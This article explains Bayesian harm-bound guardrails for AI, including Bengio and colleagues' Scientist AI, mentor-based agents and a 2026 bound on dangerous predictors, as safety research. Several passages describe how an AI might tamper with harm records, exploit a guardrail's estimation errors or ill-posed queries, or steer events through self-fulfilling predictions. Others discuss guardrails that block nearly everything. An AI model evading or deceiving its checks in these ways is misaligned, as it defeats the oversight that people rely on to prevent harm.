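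Demanding more confidence lowers α comparatively little. Reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million divides α by 50,000, the same effect as making the true theory's description about 16 bits longer.

A tiny α also doesn't matter much if the data can distinguish the theories. To remove a rival that started with the same prior, the data must favour the true theory by a factor of roughly 1/α, and the evidence multiplies with each observation. If the device's true rate is 0.001 and the rival theory's rate is 0.002, removing the rival takes about 32,000 steps on average when each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, and about 235,000 when each has a prior of 2^−100.

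The plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), where it serves a different purpose, helping a program learn to act like a human demonstrator. The program takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the program asks the human with the remaining probability.

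In a toy example, the program picked restaurant features for three clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It had about half a million models of the demonstrator and an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs averaging about 12,300 requests each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. All the models made predictions about ordinary requests, so ordinary data could eliminate the wrong ones.

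Choosing α also requires knowing something about the prior of the true theory, even though no one knows which theory is true. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below that prior and accept that designers will have to estimate it. Designers could avoid the estimate by using Proposition 4.2 and keeping every theory whose posterior is at least δ times its own prior, but that set can be infinite. With δ = 0.05, it contains every theory whose probability has not fallen by more than a factor of 20, however improbable the theory was at the start.

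### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated world where they could compute every posterior exactly. The world was a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms, like those of slot machines, without knowing what they pay. There were ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined which features earned reward. Each reward was the number of the chosen arm's features that earned reward, plus random noise that averaged zero. The agent started with equal priors on all 1,024 possible strings and chose arms with higher expected rewards more often.

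Any reward above a certain level made the bandit explode and ended the episode. That level was roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most rewarding arms tended to be the most dangerous. This setup is meant to model cases in which a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and also ended if the guardrail rejected all ten arms. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several values of the threshold C.

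| Guardrail | Probability of harm it uses | Deaths and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true one | Almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | The average over theories | No deaths at low C and frequent deaths at higher C, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | The worst in a very small set | Few rejections and frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |
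| Proposition 4.5, middling α | The worst in a medium-sized set | Similar to posterior predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | The worst in a large set | Almost every action rejected, few deaths and little reward |
| Proposition 3.3 | That of the theory with the largest product | As cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |

At C = 0.1 and high α, agents died so early that they also earned less. Many agents died at this threshold even with the cheating guardrail, which is given the exact danger of each arm, because the risks add up. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, has a 93 per cent chance of dying.

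A safety case therefore has to limit harm over the whole deployment. If the guardrail allows n actions, each with a computed limit of at most C, the probability that at least one causes harm is at most nC + δ. To keep this bound at or below 0.1 for 25 actions with δ = 0.05, C must be at most 0.002.

A second experiment measured how often the limit in Proposition 4.5 held when the agent chose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or deaths. The theorem guarantees that the limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α, which falls to zero when α reaches about 0.001. At larger values of α, the limit still held much more often than this guaranteed minimum.

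When α was large, however, the limit held mainly for less dangerous arms, where a guardrail matters least. For arms whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the computed figure was usually too low. A low enough α avoids this problem because the theorem then covers every action at once, but in this experiment a very low α also made the guardrail reject nearly everything.

The average did about as well as the worst-case rule at mid-range values of α, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule for everyday use. The test was also easy, because the hidden string was always one of the 1,024 theories.

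### Tampering with the harm records

The worst-case rule has a clearer advantage when the data can't distinguish two theories. An AI system learns about harm from records, which people or the system itself could falsify. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the harm variable means that harm has occurred with one in which it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data the system receives.

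Suppose the data have ruled out all but two theories, the first with a posterior of 0.001 and the second with 0.999. The system proposes to disable a harm sensor. Tampering is harm under the first theory, so the probability of harm is 1 under that theory and 0 under the second. The weighted average is 0.001, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action. With α = 0.0005, both theories are plausible, so the worst-case probability of harm is 1 and the guardrail blocks the action.

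This protection applies only to the first tampering. Once the records are false, they match the second theory. If the first theory gives a 99 per cent probability that some harm will appear in the records, and it doesn't, that theory's weight relative to the second falls by a factor of 100. Its posterior falls to about 0.00001, and it is no longer plausible at α = 0.0005. The guardrail would then measure harm by falsified records.

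### Overcaution

The first open problem the researchers list is how to avoid greatly overestimating harm. They note that some simple theories that fit the data may treat harmless actions as harmful, and that even an arbitrarily large data set may not rule these theories out.

The problem is severe when the list of theories is as rich as the set of computer programs. Suppose the true theory has a 100-bit description and has gained nearly all the posterior weight. A variant agrees with it about everything except one future action, which is deadly under the variant. If describing the exception takes 30 extra bits, the variant's posterior is about 2^−30 times that of the true theory. This ratio stays the same until the action is taken, because until then both theories fit the data equally well.

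The theorem requires an α of about 2^−104 in this case, so a variant remains plausible as long as its exception takes no more than about 104 bits to describe. That many bits can distinguish more than 10^31 possibilities, which is enough to specify a date on which a familiar action becomes deadly. A guardrail that followed the theorem exactly would therefore block almost everything, however much data it had.

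Designers can raise α, but then they lose the guarantee. They can also exclude such variants from the list of theories, though that raises the risk of excluding the true theory too.

A possible remedy is a mentor, a trusted human or program that acts when the system is unsure. The idea goes back to *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper considers only the most probable world models, taking enough of them to cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It asks the mentor to act when it estimates that the mentor could do sufficiently better.

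If the true world model and mentor model both have priors above zero, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. For a chosen class of events, the agent can also be made cautious enough that it will probably never be the first to cause one, even if nobody thought to list that event as harmful. The mentor could still cause one first. However, the general version is computationally intractable.

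*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer agent that uses an average instead of the worst case. Actual rewards stay between 0 and 1, but the agent's theories can include a very bad reward of −L. An agent used to high rewards therefore has little to gain from a new scheme and, as far as it can tell, a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below.

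The three-theory example shows how this resembles worst-case reasoning. Suppose the best plan is the action from that example, and harm means a reward of −200 forever, while the reward otherwise stays at 1. The expected value is 0.9892 − 0.0108 × 200, or about −1.17, so the mentor takes over. Theory C alone accounts for most of the loss, although its posterior is only 0.01. A larger L would make the agent respond to even less likely theories.

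Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's performance approaches or exceeds that of its best mentor, and they bounded how quickly the shortfall accumulates. Mentors take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. Their share of the time eventually falls to zero, but this can take very long. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each reward count 1 per cent less than the one before, the schedule in the theorem starts a mentor's turn with probability 0.01 per step around step one million. Each turn lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time. The proof still requires the true environment to have a prior above zero.

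### Errors in the computed posterior

The theorem applies to exact posteriors, which a neural network can only approximate. Small errors are easy to allow for if their size can be bounded. For example, if the computed posterior of the true theory is at least a tenth of the exact one, dividing α by ten restores the guarantee, provided that each theory's probability of harm is still correct.

The direction of an error matters more than its size. Bengio pointed out in the February essay that treating a false hypothesis as plausible only makes a system more cautious than necessary. Missing a highly probable hypothesis is the serious danger, and sampling from the network may not reveal this, because the network rarely produces hypotheses it has missed. In the three-theory example with α = 0.005, computing theory C's posterior as 0.004 instead of 0.01 would lower the limit from 0.9 to 0.01.

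Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent may also learn to exploit such errors. If a guardrail underestimates harm for one action in 10,000, a randomly chosen action will rarely trigger the error, but an agent that proposes many actions and learns which ones the guardrail allows could find one that does.

Even with accurate posteriors, a guardrail would have to find the worst plausible theory quickly enough to judge each action before it happens. A complete theory of the world would be too large for this, so the researchers hope to prove similar bounds for partial explanations, such as a short account of how an action could go wrong. They also need a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into a variable with a probability.

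*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* is a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). Its main safety result measures harm by the exact Bayesian posterior instead of the true process.

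## Scientist AI: a neural network's estimate of harm

The harm-bound theorems require exact posteriors, which computers can calculate only for small problems such as the exploding bandit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training neural networks to approximate these posteriors. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals and would only answer questions with probabilities.

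### From theories to a blocked action

The design has two learned parts. The first generates theories that explain the data, each consisting of statements linked by cause and effect. The paper calls this part the world model, but "theory generator" is a clearer name, because this part produces many candidate world models. Ideally, it would generate each theory with a probability equal to that theory's posterior probability.

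The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. Its target is the posterior predictive probability, which averages the predictions of all theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training could settle on the other theory and confidently predict that the action is safe. Averaging over both theories would put the probability of harm near one half.

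Scientist AI separates the theory generator from the inference machine because describing how something works can take much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo could learn from games it generated using those rules. Similarly, the theory generator could learn from a limited amount of real data and then produce unlimited synthetic examples for training the inference machine. These could include dangerous situations that are rare in the real data, though the examples would be realistic only if the theories were.

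Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true, rather than the probability of the next word as a language model does. If a document claims X, the system treats the fact that someone wrote X as the observation, and the truth of X as one possible cause of it.

To use the system as a guardrail, designers would describe harm in ordinary language. The theory generator would produce plausible interpretations of that description, and the inference machine would estimate the probability that an action is harmful under at least one of them. The guardrail would block the action if this probability exceeded a threshold, which the paper does not specify.

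"At least one" is a strict standard. If there are five equally likely interpretations and an action is certain to violate exactly one of them, the probability that it violates at least one is 1. Elsewhere the paper describes taking the expected probability of harm across interpretations, which would be 0.2 in this case. The choice between these rules could matter more than a moderate error in the network's estimate.

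The guardrail would also reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely unlikely. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, so if both are close to zero, tiny errors in either can produce almost any answer. An AI system looking for a way around the guardrail could exploit this.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a newer version of the guardrail. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation, in Montreal in 2025 to build the system. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before the system releases this estimate, the Predictor also estimates the probability of harm from releasing it and from withholding it. In a made-up example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that the steps would work and a 30 per cent chance that releasing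 this figure would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in harm on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, going from one in a million to two in a million is almost the same increase as going from one third to one half. The guardrail therefore has to estimate the ratio between very small probabilities accurately. Bengio and colleagues set its threshold conservatively to allow for estimation errors.

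### Fine-tuning now, Bayesian training later

The 2025 paper proposes developing two versions of Scientist AI at once, so that one is ready if dangerous AI arrives early. The short-term version is an existing frontier language model, fine-tuned to write short explanations of how an action could lead to harm and to estimate the risk. The researchers expect it to be useful but not perfectly reliable.

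The long-term plan is to train a system from scratch with an objective whose best possible solution is the Bayesian posterior. The plan avoids starting with a frontier model because such a model has learned to imitate people and could have picked up human-like goals. It may also have acquired unwanted goals through reinforcement learning. The strongest mathematical argument for Scientist AI applies to this long-term version, but most of the available evidence concerns models like those in the short-term plan.

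### Why zero loss would give the exact posterior

It is harder to estimate how likely rain is when the grass is wet than how likely wet grass is when it is raining, because one has to compare rain with every other explanation, including sprinklers and melting snow. Bayesian inference has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. A computer can often calculate a theory's score, its prior times its likelihood, but Bayes' rule divides this by the sum of all theories' scores, which usually has far too many terms to compute.

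Sampling methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo avoid calculating the sum, but they search again for each new problem and can get stuck near a few good theories. Amortised inference instead trains a neural network in advance to output approximate posterior probabilities directly, so each later query takes little computation.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are one way to do this. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, such as a theory one statement at a time. Training pushes it to produce each object with a probability proportional to the object's score. Write R(H) for the score of theory H and q(H) for the probability that the network generates it. Training also adjusts a single number Z. If there is only one order in which each theory can be built, a common version of the training loss is

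loss for H = (log Z + log q(H) − log R(H))².

This is zero exactly when Z × q(H) = R(H). Suppose it is zero for every theory. Adding up both sides over all theories gives Z on the left, because the probabilities q(H) add up to 1, and the sum of all the scores on the right. Therefore

q(H) = R(H) ÷ (the sum of all scores),

which is the posterior. Training has found the sum without anyone calculating it.

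The three theories A, B and C had posteriors of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. Their scores could be 900, 90 and 10. The loss is then zero on all three only if Z = 1,000, and dividing each score by Z gives the correct posterior. The theories' probabilities of harm were 0.001, 0.01 and 0.9, so the average weighted by the posteriors is 0.0108.

The network trains on the scores, so training can continue after the real data run out. The network can generate another theory, compute its score and learn from the difference. This is why the paper describes accuracy as limited only by computing power. However, only more data can reduce the uncertainty in the posterior itself.

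The guarantee holds only in the limit, because the proof assumes zero loss on every theory and real training stops before reaching it. A low average loss does not bound the error on any particular question, and the questions given to a guardrail may be very unusual.

The scores could also be wrong. A theory about one aspect of the world rarely determines how likely the data are, so the inference machine may have to estimate that likelihood. According to the paper, it will probably underestimate the likelihood of theories that require a lot of computation. This bias can be useful, as when chemists rely on approximations because exact quantum calculations are infeasible. But it is worrying in a guardrail, where the correct explanation of how an action would cause harm could get too little weight just because it requires so much computation.

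When the paper appeared, researchers had used these methods only for specialised theories, with networks far smaller than frontier models. The paper left open how the methods would scale.

### The theory that never comes up

In the February 2024 essay, Bengio divided a network's errors into missing hypotheses, spurious hypotheses and inaccurate weights. A missing hypothesis has a high exact posterior, but the network gives it almost no probability.

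Suppose the network has been trained only on theories A and B. It can reach zero loss on both by setting Z to 990 and generating A with probability 0.909 and B with probability 0.091. If the probability left over for C is one in a million, the network's average probability of harm is about 0.0018, a sixth of the correct 0.0108. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.005 would then allow an action that it would block if it used the exact posterior.

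Checking the network with its own samples would understate the error. C would turn up only about once in a million draws, so if an assessor draws 10,000 theories from the network, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them is C. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average probability of harm would then run from about 0.00177 to 0.00187. More samples would usually narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

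The error is obvious once someone proposes C, but thinking of C is the hard part. Its score is 10, while Z × q(C) is only about 0.001, about 10,000 times too small. The loss is therefore large, and training would raise the probability of C.

Spurious hypotheses are easier to find because the network generates them itself, and a low score then shows that their weight is too high. They can only make a guardrail more cautious if it blocks an action whenever any plausible theory predicts harm, but they can make a guardrail that uses an average less cautious. For example, a spurious theory that took half the weight and predicted no harm would reduce an average of 0.0108 to 0.0054.

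If the weights are inaccurate, the network has the right theories but assigns them slightly wrong probabilities. Developers can keep training, estimate the remaining error and use a stricter threshold to allow for it. The 2025 paper calls this error "computational uncertainty" because more computing can reduce it without more data. An error estimate based on the theories the network already generates still misses C.

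The main remedy for missing hypotheses is to take proposals from another source, such as a second generator that deliberately tries unlikely ideas. Training can use these proposals because the loss can be calculated for any theory, whatever its source. The paper compares the search for hypotheses to finding every mountain in the world using only an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain help, but only visiting every point would guarantee finding them all.

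Proposals can also come from human knowledge. Bengio suggested making the network consider every theory in the scientific literature and keep those that fit the data. Ideally, it would then miss only theories that people had missed too. Known theories would also tend to have higher priors, since a short reference can identify them. But a guardrail that covers all the relevant chemistry could still leave out a particular accident, because a general theory doesn't spell out how a new action could go wrong.

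A system can also search longer before answering a difficult question, as AlphaGo explores possible continuations before choosing a move. A guardrail would naturally search for theories under which the action causes harm. With the exact posterior, five out of six theories sampled in this way would be C, because C accounts for five sixths of the total probability of harm. But a network that has missed C would rarely find it in this search either, unless the search used proposals from outside the network.

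Bengio pointed out that if the same network chooses actions and checks them for harm, any theory it lacks is missing from both tasks. That offers some protection, because the system could not deliberately use a theory it didn't have. The protection disappears when the guardrail checks a different AI system, which may have knowledge the guardrail lacks. The 2025 paper therefore requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards.

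### How good are learned probabilities?

The closest existing test of amortised inference comes from simulation-based inference, in which scientists run a simulator with many different settings and train a network to infer a posterior over the settings from the results. They know the true setting behind each simulated result, so they can check whether a region with 95 per cent of the posterior contains it 95 per cent of the time. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) ran this check on several leading methods in *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?* and found that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors, with regions that contained the true setting too rarely. Averaging several networks reduced the problem but did not remove it.

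These networks had the advantages that Scientist AI would have, including unlimited synthetic data and a well-defined correct answer, and their tasks were much simpler. They were still sometimes overconfident. Wicker and colleagues saw a related effect with the simulated puck, where the approximation that understated uncertainty made the controller look safer.

The short-term plan depends on how good today's language models are. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models gave probabilities that were consistent with each other. A typical problem described several sources' reports on a claim and how accurate each source had been before. Each model estimated the probability that the claim was true. In separate conversations, it also estimated the probability that a particular source was careful, and the probability of the claim both if that source was careful and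 if it was careless.

These answers should agree. Suppose the probability that the source is careful is 0.7, and the claim has a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it isn't. The direct answer should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Scientist AI would use the same kind of calculation to average over theories.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with direct answers that differed from the combined ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. GLM 5.3's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging repeated answers should reduce them.

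Consistency is useful partly because anyone can check it without knowing the right answer. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. But consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.34 in log-odds, about four times its average inconsistency. Near 50 per cent, an error of that size is about eight percentage points.

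Splitting a question into parts did not always improve accuracy. On Gemini's most inconsistent problems, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one 64 per cent of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the combined answers had larger errors on average. Longer reasoning did not make the models more consistent. None of the seven models had the training that LawZero proposes, which would penalise such inconsistencies, so the results are only a baseline for a fine-tuned guardrail.

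There is also no theoretical reason to expect that starting point to be well calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 20 per cent happen about 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives conditions under which a language model should be calibrated about the meaning of its answers after learning to predict text. The questions must resemble the training data, and the model must be able to predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. Frontier models usually go through reinforcement learning, which the theory does not cover, and use step-by-step reasoning, which the theory predicts can break calibration.

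### One in a million

Potash chose only problems whose true answers lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and counted any probability below 1 per cent as 1 per cent. A guardrail against severe harm would need to distinguish much smaller probabilities.

The usual measures of calibration are of little help when harm is rare. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by their stated confidence, compares that confidence with how often the predictions are correct, and averages the gaps. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports errors between 0.058 and 0.275 for one training method based on posteriors, using 15 bins. If one action in a million was harmful, a guardrail that always gave harm a probability of zero would have an error of only 0.000001 by the same measure, even though it would never block anything.

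Ordinary training on recorded outcomes has the same weakness. A common training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. Suppose the true probability of harm is one in a million, but the model estimates one in a billion. This error adds about 0.000006 to the average loss. An estimate of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6 adds about 0.02, over 3,000 times as much. Training will therefore correct the second error long before the first, although the first understates the risk by a factor of a thousand.

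A direct test takes a very large number of cases. If the true probability of harm is p, the probability that n independent cases all end without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below one in a million at 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05 when p is one in a million, which requires about three million cases without harm. If one case ends in harm, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. A rate below one in a billion would require three billion cases without harm.

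The cases must also be similar to those the guardrail will face later. An office assistant's record is weak evidence about actions in a chemistry laboratory, and a new AI model may propose actions that no earlier one did. Simulations can supply millions of cases, but their results depend on how accurately the simulator represents harm. In real deployment, nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been harmful, and some harms take years to appear.

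Even a guardrail that passed the test could be badly wrong about particular actions. Suppose it gives every action in a group a one-in-a-million probability of harm, but one action in a thousand actually has a probability of 0.001 and the rest are harmless. The guardrail is calibrated for the group as a whole. But if an AI system learns to choose the risky kind every time, the rate of harm becomes a thousand times higher than the estimate.

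Choosing the guardrail's threshold from limited data is another source of error. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes a monitor that stops a language model when the safety score of its latest step falls too low. The false alarm rate in a small test set may be low by luck, so developers need to choose a more conservative threshold than the test suggests. The rate at which a guardrail misses harmful actions may also be low by luck in a small test set, and calls for the same caution.

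In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that a small language model would produce a given unlikely output, without waiting for it to happen. The inputs came from precisely defined distributions. One approach searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for this search. Another fits a simple distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare cases.

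The searching methods did better than the extrapolation methods. For two of the models, their average losses over eight kinds of input ranged from 2.2 to 3.3, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 for extrapolation and 6.5 to 6.9 for guessing the same probability every time. These errors occurred even though the researchers had complete access to the models and knew the exact distribution of inputs. A guardrail estimating harm in the outside world would have neither. Searching also works less well when it misses the inputs that matter, much as a theory generator does when it misses a theory.

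In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead measured how likely each of many test queries was to produce a dangerous response, and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. They extended this pattern to forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method would help a developer whose tests are much smaller than the planned deployment. But it relies on the pattern continuing, and it estimates how often a model gives a dangerous response, which is easier to observe than whether the response leads to harm.

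### No results yet from a working guardrail

LawZero does not appear to have published any measurements of how well a Scientist AI guardrail estimates harm. In late November 2026, its *Research* page listed three papers: the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview of the design, and a report of experiments on whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect changes to their own internal activity. The models often could, but the experiments did not involve a guardrail.

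The list omitted the 2026 paper with the newer safety theorem. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced that paper, describes it as a formal argument that rests on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

The organisation is now trying to build the system. It had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*), and its immediate goal was to make a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

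## A proof about training the estimator

A neural network that estimates the probability of harm will make errors, and nobody can check most of them against the exact posterior. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026, revised in July), Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability that training such a network produces a dangerous one. The bound is the product of two quantities that nobody can yet calculate, and the case for safety depends on informal arguments that the product is small.

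### Facts, claims and explanations

The 2025 design already treated a claim as evidence that someone made it. In the 2026 paper, every statement in the training data has one of two forms. A factual statement records a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proved theorem. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time.

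The Predictor, written Q, returns a probability Q(y | x) for a statement y in a context x. It keeps no memory between queries. A second model, the Explainer, has roughly the same role as the theory generator in the 2025 design. It generates unobserved statements that might explain a record, and the Predictor assigns each one a probability.

Whenever a record contains a claim, the suggestions must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to assign a probability to that statement, even in fields such as history, where nearly all the data is what people have said. A user can later ask, in the factual form, whether the claim is true.

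This works only if the factual form keeps its ordinary meaning for statements that the network never saw labelled as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact about the world can explain what many people say, and a distorted meaning would fit that evidence less well. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. Bengio (2025) admitted in a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that he could not completely rule out a drift in meaning.

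### When the Predictor counts as accurate

Training minimises a loss J that is zero only if Q equals the target Pₙ, the exact posterior after n records. An accurate Predictor must approach Pₙ, express any ambiguity in a statement as uncertainty, and rarely assign a probability near 0 or 1 when Pₙ does not.

That last condition is defined using a tolerance ρ. The Predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ, or makes the matching error near 1. With ρ = 0.02, it fails if it puts the probability of harm below 1 per cent when the posterior probability is above 2 per cent. In every failure, Q and Pₙ differ by more than ρ/2. So if Q converges to Pₙ on all but a vanishing share of the queries in deployment, the share of failures vanishes too.

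The proof is correct, but the paper assumes convergence, which is the hard part, and gives no rate for it. A guardrail that has to recognise one-in-a-million risks needs a ρ of about two in a million, and nobody knows how much training that would take. Even with a ρ that small, the Predictor could be overconfident on a few unusual queries.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

A predictor can be accurate and still steer events. Suppose a walker starts at 0 on a line and hears a prediction before each step. If the predicted probability of moving right is between 1/4 and 3/4, the walker moves right with exactly that probability, so any prediction in this range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could announce 3/4 whenever the walker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever the walker is to the right. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated, and they would keep the walker near 5.

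Rewarding a system for predicting future events accurately could encourage this kind of steering, because some futures are easier to predict than others. In a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the extreme example of a system that kills everyone because that would make the world easier to predict.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. Developers may judge the network by how well it explains a fixed set of past data, but they must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what its answers cause or are likely to cause. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, by treating each released answer as an intervention. It estimates how probable y would be if the system released the answer q. When several answers would make themselves true, code outside the Predictor chooses one by explicit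 rules that people can audit. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the accurate evaluation of such what-if questions as an open problem.

The 2026 paper also defines invariance mathematically. A predictor is invariant if, under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, it answers the relabelled questions exactly as it answers the originals. This excludes only goals that some such relabelling would move. For the walker, swapping left and right is one such relabelling, so the prediction at −3 must mirror the prediction at 3. The predictor that steers towards 5 breaks this rule because it pushes right at both positions. A predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies it because it pushes left at 3 and right at −3.

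Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is invariant, because it depends only on the prior and the past data, and the relabelling changes neither. Showing that a training procedure is invariant is much harder, and they acknowledge that testing a network's behaviour can't easily settle the question.

### The bound

Neither a randomly initialised network nor the exact posterior has coherent goals. Training moves the network from the first towards the second but stops before reaching it, so the theorem has to cover the networks in between.

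| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | The harmful event that designers want to avoid |
| α | The guardrail's limit for one answer: the system withholds an answer if Q estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by α or more |
| a_H(Q) | The rise in the log-odds of H over the whole deployment, compared with never answering, as measured by Pₙ (a fall counts as zero) |
| A_safe | The largest acceptable value of a_H(Q) |
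| Loss band | All Predictors whose loss J lies in the same narrow interval |
| R_shell | The largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at initialisation |
| C_bad | A limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share, in any band and at any step |

H is a sentence in ordinary language. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a mathematical formula for harm is essentially impossible in matters that involve people and society.

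A Predictor is dangerous if a_H(Q) is greater than A_safe. The theorem is that, at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

It requires C_bad to be finite. It also requires that training never reach a set of Predictors that had zero probability at initialisation.

In any loss band, the share of dangerous Predictors at initialisation is at most R_shell, and training multiplies this share by at most C_bad. The share in each band after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Because this bound is the same for every band, it also applies to the overall share, whatever proportion of Predictors ends up in each band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, at most one training run in a million would produce a dangerous Predictor.

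The algebra doesn't use Bayes' rule or consequence-invariant training, so it would apply equally to a network trained by reinforcement learning, though C_bad might then be enormous. If R_shell were one in a billion and training always produced a dangerous Predictor, C_bad would have to be at least a billion. The bound would then be at least 1, so it would be true but useless.

### A probability over training runs

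The one in a million in this example is a frequency over repeated training runs, each with new random starting weights and a new order of data. It is not the probability that harm occurs. A Predictor that doesn't count as dangerous may still raise the risk by up to A_safe. If A_safe is 0.1, the odds of H can rise by about 10.5 per cent, which would raise a 1 per cent risk to about 1.1 per cent.

The posterior, not the true process, determines this rise. The earlier theorem about exact posteriors limited the true probability of harm at a stated confidence level. Here, a Predictor can count as safe and still cause serious harm if the posterior underestimates that harm.

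To avoid infinite log-odds, the definition also replaces every probability below a chosen floor with the floor. With a floor of one in a million, an increase from one in a billion to one in a million counts as no increase. Designers who care about very rare catastrophes would therefore need a very low floor.

The proof also assumes that a system guided by the exact posterior would stay within A_safe. This might not hold, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and small increases can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of H by 0.01, a one-in-a-million risk could grow to about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone must check this assumption for each deployment. If it were false, the Predictors closest to the posterior would probably be dangerous too, so R_shell could be close to 1.

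### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many wrong answers that all support the same outcome. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms many initially healthy users. Suppose the harm requires the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. In his talk, Bengio compared this to winning at Go by playing random moves. If one move in 100 is good enough and the game takes 100 of them, the chance of winning is 10^−200.

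Bengio and colleagues present the chatbot calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without something like independence, we have little reason to expect such tiny numbers. Neural networks use the same internal features to answer many questions, so one gap in what a network has learned can cause thousands of errors. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has failed to learn that gradual manipulation is harmful. That gap could cause all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share of Predictors would be about 0.001.

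A network that had missed theory C in the earlier example would likewise underestimate harm on every query where C matters. Its errors would look coordinated even though it had no goal. Such a Predictor counts as dangerous under the theorem, but the comparison with a long series of lucky moves no longer applies.

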